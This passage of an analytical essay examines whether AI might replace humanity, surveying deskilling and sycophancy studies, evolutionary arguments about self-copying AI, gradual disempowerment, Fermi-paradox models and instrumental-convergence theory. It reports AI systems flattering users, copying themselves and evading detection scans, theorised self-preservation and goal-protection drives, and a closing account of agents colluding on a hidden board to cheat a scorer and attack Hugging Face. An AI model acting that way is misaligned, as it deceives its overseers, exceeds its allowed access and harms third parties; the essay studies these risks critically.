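Most of those experiments used systems that are now obsolete, but a more recent study found the same problem. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details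 or failed to pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

AI again looks more promising for work that involves producing something. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for real products. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. AI made up for gaps in individuals' knowledge, since specialists in research and in marketing both produced more balanced proposals with it.

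People may also lose skills they stop practising. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

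That is a large drop in a short time. If AI caused it, the loop between tools and weak bodies would be repeating itself with judgement. But nobody assigned the doctors or the patients at random, and the centres may have become busier or seen different patients. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used AI, which is also below the original rate. That difference is small enough that it could be chance, but it may mean that something besides lost skill had changed. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to months with and without AI, and then tested all of them unaided, would give much stronger evidence.

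People can lose a skill to a machine and still be better off. Few regret that calculators have made them worse at long division. Whether they are better off depends on how often the machine is unavailable or wrong, and on whether anyone can still recognize its errors.

### Frailty of character

In Plato's myth, as SparkNotes summarises it, people who had the arts still lived scattered and defenceless after the theft of fire, until Zeus gave all of them respect and justice so that they could live together. Technical skill had not made up for their failings of character, and it isn't obvious that AI will either.

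AI can change people's minds for the better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their views with a chatbot that answered their specific evidence. Their confidence in the theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. But mistaken belief is a failure of judgement, and vanity, selfishness and cowardice are harder to correct by argument. A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot also has some reason to indulge these faults.

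*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers more highly, so giving users what they prefer would make the problem worse.

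The persuasion that weakened belief in conspiracy theories can serve any purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Such a system could help a charity overcome people's stinginess or help a fraudster exploit their trust. In an earlier study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and others found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People have long been vulnerable to good talkers, and AI may make this frailty more harmful, depending largely on who controls the system and what they want.

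### The weaknesses of AI

A machine that makes up for human frailty may still have frailties of its own. *Arnold Gehlen* (Grigenti, 2016) describes machines in Gehlen's theory as an exact reflection of our weaknesses, meaning that they have the strengths we lack. But AI that learns from human records can also repeat our weaknesses.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost to estimate how ill they were. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A widely used program makes the same mistake in every hospital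 that installs it, so it can harm far more patients than one prejudiced doctor. But researchers could also find and measure the program's error far more easily than the same error in thousands of doctors.

AI also depends on a lot of equipment and electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip used to train large models can draw 700. One Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company supplies. A person who relies on AI for judgement therefore also relies on both companies and the power grid.

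Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need us to feed and repair them, and machines still need a lot of upkeep. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to known or suspected hardware faults. Engineers had to do major work by hand only three times. Software handled the rest and could restart the training without a broken chip, though it couldn't make a replacement.

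## Whether AI would replace the species that built it

Butler expected machines to treat us well because they would need us, but that reason disappears if AI can run its own power stations and chip factories. Some writers expect natural selection among AI systems to produce machines that put themselves first. Others expect people to merge with AI, or to lose control of their institutions without any machine intending it. Astronomers have also asked why we see no sign of alien machines if machines regularly replace their makers.

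### Natural selection without genes

Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. In his account, they will vary because companies and armies will want different systems for different jobs. They will inherit traits because developers build new systems from the code, data and designs of old ones. And they will reproduce at different rates because people adopt some systems much more widely than others.

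Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, uses web browsers to show that natural selection doesn't require anything like birth. Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable and lost users to Chrome, which kept adding features. Microsoft later built its Edge browser on the same technology as Chrome. Asa Gray had to imagine boats that could breed, but Hendrycks's argument requires only that each version resemble the one before it.

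Traits that help an AI system outperform its rivals or stay in use would tend to spread. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's system has every option the first has, plus illegal ones, so it does better whenever a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed. A system built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than a standalone one, so it is more likely to be running in ten years. A system that merely seems useful may spread as readily as one that is useful. People already select for something like this when they rate flattering chatbots above honest ones.

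Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help a system spread at the expense of others. For example, a lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more cubs of its own, even if it feels no malice. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably have little regard for people, and that careful developers can't prevent this alone because less careful ones will outcompete them. He also expects the change to be fast, since software can go through many generations in the time people go through one.

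Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet, though, that meeting them settles very little. Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value of the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. The covariance (Cov) measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The expected value (E) covers all changes to the trait during copying. In biology these are mostly mutations, but in AI they include engineers' deliberate changes.

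Suppose half of all AI systems cut corners, and that each of these leaves an average of 1.2 copies a year while each honest system leaves one. Selection alone raises the share of corner-cutters from 50% to 54.5% in a year. If developers also retrain the copies and make one in ten of the corner-cutters honest, the share falls to 49.1%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, but corner-cutting spreads only without the retraining. So the argument works only if selection is stronger than the developers' corrections, and nobody has measured either.

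### How quickly delegation could spread

In Hendrycks's account, the main pressure is on people to give AI more control. For example, a company checks every advertisement its AI writes, finds nothing wrong for a year, and stops checking. Later it asks the AI for a whole campaign without specifying the advertisements, and gives it a budget and perhaps the power to hire. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind those that do.

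Suppose organisations that delegate most of their decisions to AI start at 1% of an economy, and their size relative to everyone else's grows by 5% a year. They would make up half the economy after about 94 years. The ratio has to grow 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 years. If the ratio grew by 50% a year instead, it would take about 11 years. The economy's overall growth rate doesn't affect these results.

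The model is fragile because its result depends on an advantage that people can change. If a tax or a requirement for human approval cut that advantage to 1%, the delegators would need about 460 years to reach half the economy. If either measure made delegation a net loss, their share would shrink. The measure would have to cover every competitor, including foreign rivals, a difficulty that governments and AI companies already face.

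The advantage might also fall without any rule, because organisations will probably start by delegating the decisions that AI makes best. The change could also go faster than the model predicts, because organisations that see their rivals winning can copy them instead of slowly shrinking. Even if half the organisations delegated their decisions, AI would not yet control the economy, and the owners might still be able to take the decisions back.

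### Breeders and pests

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Dairy cows meet them too, and farmers have bred cows to be docile. The outcome depends on who does the selecting. Customers and regulators mostly want obedient AI, so even intense market competition could produce docile systems.

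They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In a standard case, parents pass many small random variations down to their offspring. AI companies copy improvements from each other, so features also pass between lineages. Engineers can redesign a whole system at once instead of waiting for small changes to add up. Most importantly, they have some idea beforehand of what a change will do. The more this foresight guides AI development, the less we can infer about its results from lions and parasites.

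This is a good objection to Hendrycks's use of "selfish". The genes for a poodle's fluffy coat are selfish in the sense that they get copied, but they get copied because people like the coat, and the poodle is no threat to anyone. The objection doesn't apply to some of the examples, though. An AI that breaks the law without getting caught is dangerous because of the very thing some buyer wants it for. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that the harm then comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes. That is true, but people could still lose control to machines that bad buyers selected, just as they could to machines that nobody selected.

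The most prominent recent warning is *Evolvable AI*, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). It distinguishes breeder scenarios, where people decide which systems reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, where systems copy themselves without anyone choosing among them. Tierra, an early artificial life experiment, was an ecosystem in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites.

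They think that some current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are getting closer to this. In that system, a language model rewrites programs that write code, and the promising versions are kept. But Boudry points out that the programs are selected for scoring well on coding tests that people chose, which makes the process a form of selective breeding.

The two sides also disagree about whether breeding would keep AI tame. One side argues that farmers selected for coats, milk and the size of corn stalks, none of which helps an animal or plant escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets us control other species. Boudry answers that people have bred stronger chess programs for decades without making them any harder to control. I doubt that chess is good evidence here, because a chess program learns nothing about the people who run it, while a general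 assistant learns a great deal. His stronger point is that being able to escape is different from trying to. Whether a capable system would seek power as a means to its other goals is a separate question that doesn't depend on evolution.

Boudry also notes that developers retrain models that deceive people, so deception seems to be a disadvantage. But developers can retrain a model for deception only if they notice it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make the related point in *Reply to Boudry* that people have to judge complicated systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare, catastrophic failure.

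Imperfect control could make things worse by favouring the copies that evade it. Suppose a security scan deletes 99.9% of the unauthorised copies of an AI, but one copy in a million belongs to a kind the scan can't detect. If the survivors multiply back to their old numbers after each scan, the undetectable kind makes up about one copy in a thousand after the first scan and half of them after the second. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that Müller and his co-authors therefore want human control over the reproduction of AI to be "absolute and complete". They add that the danger doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since the rabies virus has no intelligence and still manipulates mammals.

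Boudry agrees that AI reproducing in the wild would be very hard to eradicate, and thinks it will probably happen at some point. He expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe, as with computer viruses, which have circulated for decades without infecting every machine. But Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most computer viruses have no source of mutations and so are only a marginal case of natural selection. Our experience with them therefore doesn't show how we would fare against AI that evolves.

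It is hard to say how close any of this is. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models exploited security holes to copy themselves onto other machines. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. To evolve, the copies would also need a steady supply of computing power and heritable differences that affect how well they spread. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without a way to measure when a system has crossed from one to the other.

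Much of the reply rests on the precautionary principle. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, we should prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. That may well be a good reason to regulate self-copying AI now, but it isn't evidence that AI will probably replace us.

### Major transitions and merger

Szathmáry has warned that evolvable AI might bring a new "major transition" in which it replaces or at least dominates us. He and John Maynard Smith introduced that term in 1995 for a few great changes in how life is organised. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged into cells with a nucleus, single cells formed bodies, and some animals formed societies like those of ants. In each case, things that had reproduced on their own could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger.

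Critics complained that the original list of eight transitions had no common principle. As Mills and colleagues explain, biologists have since narrowed the idea of a transition to the appearance of a new population of evolutionary individuals, which are things that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as units. Your liver cells divide, but natural selection acts mainly on you, because those cells leave no descendants after you die.

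People who call AI the next major transition are using a term from biology, but the framework it comes from gives no reason to expect another transition. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that the transitions they described could easily have failed to happen, and that there may never be any more.

AI that displaced people would also be an odd example, because it would not be made of formerly independent individuals. Transmissible cancers are a closer match. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes how they begin as an animal's own cells, escape the controls of its body, and spread to other animals as a separate lineage. One of them, which has been killing Tasmanian devils, shows that a lineage can produce something that kills its members. But such a cancer can't survive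 without hosts, whereas AI perhaps could survive without people.

Rainey is mainly interested in a friendlier outcome. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) propose that people and AI might come to depend on each other so heavily that selection acts on them as one unit. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares this to the way complex cells arose from the merger of two microbes, and calls the idea speculative.

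The hard part of humans and AI evolving as a unit is inheritance. Rainey (2023) suggests in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that parents could pass on their AI by copying its algorithms to their children's devices. Children would then inherit both genes and software from their parents. If some combinations of the two led to more children than others, selection would favour those combinations, not just the better genes or software.

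In the 2026 paper, Rainey separates three routes. AI might remain shared infrastructure that doesn't reproduce but changes which people thrive. It might form lineages of its own that enter partnerships with people, as the bacterium did with its host. Or it might become part of human development, inherited by each generation from the last. Only the partnership and the inherited AI could produce a new individual, and he thinks today's language models broadly fit the infrastructure route. Children in one family use much the same models as the children next door, and everybody gets a new version when the company releases one, so selection between families has almost no variation to act on.

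It would also be slow. If people with inherited AI had 10% more surviving children in each generation, they would need about 48 generations to go from 1% of the population to half, or around 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. In the model of delegation, organisations could go from 1% to half in decades. Rainey accepts that social arrangements could tie the fates of people and AI together from outside, which might speed up the process, but this would need institutions that don't exist yet.

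Even if people successfully merged with AI, it might be unclear which had replaced the other. The mitochondria in nearly every cell of our bodies descend from a bacterium that merged with another microbe. That bacterium was extremely successful in its number of descendants, but human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, compared with thousands in a typical free-living bacterium, and they can't live alone. People who merged with AI might end up in the position of the host or in that of the mitochondria. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) points out that the result wouldn't necessarily have a single mind either, since evolutionary individuality and cognitive individuality are different.

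### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI reproducing itself, deceiving anyone or wanting power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set out this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of laws, elections and consumer choice. But institutions have also needed people, and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

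Companies need workers and customers. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so they have to worry about strikes and mutinies even if they rig elections. Ideas and customs spread only if people adopt them. Once AI can do the work, the fighting and much of the writing, companies, governments and cultures can carry on with less regard for what most people want.

The losses can then reinforce each other. A company that has grown rich on AI labour can lobby for laws that make it richer. Voters who no longer earn much have less money to oppose those laws, and they may depend on AI to explain them. This could happen even if each decision to delegate is sensible for whoever makes it and each AI does exactly what its owner asks. Making individual systems obedient would therefore not solve this problem, though it would solve the one Hendrycks describes.

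In the model of delegation, once AI-run organisations have reached half of the economy, any single owner who took decisions back from AI would lose money to the others. By then the government might also depend on those organisations for most of its revenue. People would still be alive, and perhaps quite comfortable, roughly as Butler predicted, except that the machines would not need them.

States funded by oil are a rough precedent. Their governments need taxpayers less, and several give citizens generous benefits but little political say. Researchers disagree about how much oil is to blame for that lack of say. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, and it remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government loses a material reason to listen to its people, at least if those institutions are already strong.

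Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies court them because they vote and own property. The comparison isn't perfect, since pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, but it does show that political power doesn't automatically go to whoever does the work. Gradual disempowerment seems to me the most plausible route to replacement on Earth, because it needs the fewest assumptions about what AI would be like. It does need assumptions about politics, which people can still influence.

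### The silence of the sky

If machines commonly replaced their makers, some of them should have had a very long time to spread. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy's disc, about 100,000 light-years, in ten million years, or about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations, is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is supposed to have asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Dick offered his postbiological universe as an answer, but in one respect it makes the paradox harder to resolve, because machines can travel more easily than animals.

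In the 2024 paper *Is Artificial Intelligence the Great Filter That Makes Advanced Technical Civilisations Rare in the Universe?*, the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that AI may be the great filter, a step that almost no civilisation or its ancestors get past. He thinks technical civilisations may typically last less than 200 years. AI improves within decades, while a self-sufficient settlement on another planet takes much longer to build, so a civilisation would face the danger from AI while it still lived on only one planet.

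Such short lives would explain the silence well. The number of civilisations at any moment is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. If the galaxy produced one every century and each lasted 200 years, about two would exist at a time, probably too far apart to notice each other. If each lasted ten million years, there would be 100,000. But the 200-year figure comes from an argument about our own prospects, as nobody has observed a civilisation ending in this way.

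An obvious objection to Garrett's proposal is that AI able to destroy its makers would still be there afterwards, and could build transmitters and probes as well as they could, perhaps better. The proposal explains the silence only if the AI also disappears or keeps quiet. It might disappear if its makers used it to fight a war that wrecked everything, or if it destroyed them before it could make its own chips and then broke down for want of spare parts. Either could happen to one civilisation, but one or the other would have to happen to nearly all of them. If it did, the replacement version of the claim would be false, because nothing would be left to take the makers' place.

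### Two models of a galaxy with AI

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to work out which kind of intelligence is more common by applying the Drake equation separately to biological civilisations and to AI. Because nobody knows the right values, he drew each factor at random from a wide range 100,000 times and counted how often each outcome occurred.

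For AI, he lowered the minimum of one factor. The chance that an intelligent species develops interstellar communication ranged from 1% to 100%, while the chance that it builds AI able to communicate this way ranged from 0.01% to 100%. To compensate, he assumed a longer lifetime for AI in most versions of the calculation. The results for the Milky Way were as follows.

| Median lifetime assumed | Biological civilisations only | AI present | Neither |
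|---|---|---|---|
| Biological 1,000 years, AI 1 million years | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| Both 1 million years | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Biological 1,000 years, AI 100 million years | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% |

De Visscher concludes that artificial intelligence probably prevails over biological intelligence, whatever the details. But he counted AI as dominant wherever the expected number of AI civilisations was above one, no matter how many biological ones there were. When both kinds had the same lifetimes, biological civilisations were roughly 100 times as numerous, and AI still counted as dominant. He justifies this rule by assuming that AI spreads faster. The model therefore assumes that AI overtakes its makers, so it can't be evidence that AI would.

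In his simulations of the whole observable universe, AI dominated in over 99% of runs, but this figure is even less informative because, with so many galaxies, almost anything possible will happen somewhere. The results also depend on life being fairly common. When he made the origin of life extremely unlikely, the galaxy was empty about 95% of the time.

These percentages do not include the evidence from the silence itself. If we were certain that we would have noticed any AI in the galaxy, we could discard the 48.2% of cases in the first row that contain AI, and the chance of an empty galaxy would rise from 36% to 70%. The change would be smaller if AI were harder to notice, and the percentages would hardly move if AI were usually invisible to us.

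In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that surviving AI would leave traces. The paper presents a hypothesis with rough estimates, not a simulation. He thinks the threshold that matters is when a civilisation can sustain a self-extending industry beyond its home planet, with AI doing nearly all the work. Past that point, he argues, sending machines to other stars would take so few resources and be so useful that not every civilisation would refuse.

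The estimates make this look easy. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar panels in space could collect in about a day. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could reach 10,000 nearby star systems in 10,000 years. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be a million to a billion outposts after a few million years. Ivliev infers that no old, stable civilisation in our part of the galaxy has ever crossed the threshold.

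The estimates leave out the machinery that would slow the probe down and build copies of it, and nobody knows whether that would fit into ten kilograms. A more basic problem is that Ivliev expects the expansion to be quiet, with small probes and little wasted energy, and no current telescope could spot a 10-kilogram object in the asteroid belt. The quieter the machines are, the less we learn from not having seen them, which weakens his argument from their absence.

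He also has to assume that some civilisation would want to expand. The astronomer Sergey Popov, whose work he discusses, thinks that rational AI might see no point in expanding. This seems plausible for some civilisations, but a single one that did expand would be enough to fill the galaxy, so the more civilisations there are, the harder it is to believe that none of them expanded.

### What the silence counts against

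We have seen no sign of AI built by other species. This is evidence against a galaxy in which planets with life usually produce a technological species, that species usually builds AI, and the AI usually lasts, spreads and becomes visible. If the galaxy has ten billion planets with life, even a one-in-a-million chance of all this happening on each planet would give about ten thousand cases. To expect fewer than one, the chance per planet would have to be below one in ten billion.

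But we can't tell from the silence which of these steps is the unlikely one. Perhaps only one living planet in a trillion produces a technological species, and all such species go on to fill their surroundings with machines. Perhaps technological species are common and none of them builds AI, because they forbid it or lose interest. They might all build it and then die with it, as Garrett fears, or it might thrive everywhere without being noticeable. All of these would produce the empty sky we see, so we have to choose between them on other grounds, such as the fossil record or the behaviour of AI companies.

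We also can't tell from the silence whether AI replaces its makers or serves them. A civilisation that used obedient machines to explore the galaxy would leave the same probes and transmitters as machines that had got rid of their makers. If the evolution step explains all of the silence, the silence has no bearing on our own future, because that step has already happened here.

The search for oxygen on Earth-like planets, which could test the hard-steps model, could also narrow these possibilities. If oxygen from living things turned out to be common, the rarity of life would be a weaker explanation for the silence, and later steps would have to explain more of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has therefore argued that finding life on another planet would be bad news for us, and that the more complex the life, the worse the news. Some of the later explanations are harmless, such as a preference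 for staying at home, but it would also become more probable that civilisations destroy themselves with their own technology.

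## How the claim compares with instrumental convergence

People who worry that AI will seek power usually rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as resources and self-preservation. This thesis is about how an agent pursues its goals, so it differs from the claim that intelligence inevitably leads to AI, which is about what a species does over its history. The two are easy to confuse because on both views the outcome hardly depends on what anyone in particular wants.

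### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess. Even if nobody had programmed it to value survival or wealth, it would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also try to get more computers so that it could play more chess, and it would have no particular reason to care whom it hurt.

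Omohundro also expected such a robot to protect its goals. If somebody gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, it would go on to destroy the books it now values. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to prevent changes to its goals.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the argument further. He first defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If he is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent AI would be wise or kind. He then listed five intermediate goals that would help with a wide range of final goals:

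- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals unchanged, because a future self with other goals would stop pursuing the present ones
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions
- technological perfection, because better technology gets more out of the same materials
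- resource acquisition, because almost any project needs matter and energy.

An agent with a modest final goal won't necessarily behave modestly. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing more useful to do.

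### Three times in four

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a simple example, an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a single outcome, such as permanent shutdown, and the other lets it pick any of three further outcomes. The agent cares only about where it ends up. We don't know its preferences, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of being the best, so three times in four the best policy is to avoid shutdown and keep the other options open. With 99 further outcomes instead of three, this would be the best policy 99 times in 100.

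The agent in this case avoids shutdown only because what it wants is more likely to be in an outcome other than shutdown, not because it fears shutdown or enjoys having options.

Random rewards aren't essential either. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, and only six put the 4 on shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. This holds whichever rewards we start with.

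They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is subtracted because the agent is already there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into roughly an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, while a state from which the agent can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3.

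The theorem assumes that the number of states is finite, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that it follows the best possible policy. It also requires a choice in which each action leads to states the agent can't otherwise reach. Even in these models, seeking power isn't always best. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which an action leads to a state where the agent has more power, but has only a one-in-three chance of being the best move because it is a detour for most reward functions.

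*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) cautions that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the earlier paper's assumption that agents act optimally. It covers any way of making decisions that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, along with many others that a change of settings can redirect from one outcome to another. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the result to trained AI only insofar as the AI optimises the reward that its developers used in training. Whether trained systems do that is an empirical question.

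### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. In defining convergence, Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do directly from what would help it.

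Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires. He gives every possible world a score for how well it satisfies Sia, and assumes that the scores are independent and that no world has a higher expected score than another. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one would make her richer or keep her alive.

He does find three biases. Sia will tend to preserve her desires, as Bostrom thought. She will tend towards acts that leave her more choices later, which fits the theorem. And when she has more than two acts to choose from, she will tend towards those that leave less to chance, because a gamble's expected value averages over several outcomes and so is less often extremely high. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, two others are coin flips, all five possible outcomes are different, and Sia's scores follow a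 normal distribution. The certain act is then the best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. For example, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology first.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with so little downside that it would hardly ever be irrational to do so. Gallow answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say what downsides Sia would face without knowing her desires. His answer is fair if her desires are random, but nobody plans to build an AI with random desires. Companies train AI to do research or run businesses, and money and computing power help with both. Such training makes resource-seeking more likely than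 Gallow's model suggests. It also makes the AI's goals less alien than Bostrom feared, which gives some reason to expect them to include limits.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin says that an argument like Bostrom's depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the dangerous version of the thesis.

### Thorstad's catastrophic goal pursuit

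Even an agent that pursues power need not pursue much of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks nobody has established it.

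One of Thorstad's objections concerns how the theorem counts outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the agent has three outcomes elsewhere, a count like the earlier one gives Dreamland a 75% chance of containing the best outcome. So either we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what a real agent would do.

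A defender of the theorem would probably reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, so they shouldn't count as nine separate chances. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but notes that accepting it means giving up the counting on which the theorem relies. He adds that an agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have made it do something else. To predict an agent's behaviour, we need to know which values training tends to produce, and we have no reason to think that training produces a random rearrangement.

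These objections seem right, and they considerably weaken the theorem as evidence about real AI. They weaken Omohundro's argument less, because it doesn't rely on counting. A robot whose goal is to play as much chess as possible has a reason to avoid shutdown no matter how many states Dreamland has.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced AI would have such crude goals. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand ordinary morality, but much weaker evidence about how an AI system would behave over several days of work on a hard problem when nobody has asked it about ethics.

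### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence of that kind. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work independently on a very hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a hidden message board and set up a chain of command. Roughly 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

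Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Much of the activity on the board was about how to trick the scorer, the program that marked the test. They wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In both accounts, the attack was a means of getting a better score.

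This looks a lot like instrumental convergence on a small scale. As far as anyone has reported, nobody gave the agents the goal of getting into another company's computers. They sought information, access and each other's help because these were useful for a narrow task. When the agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, it handed its work to a new agent with more. This is consistent with Bostrom's suggestion that, for software, preserving a goal may matter more than preserving any particular copy.

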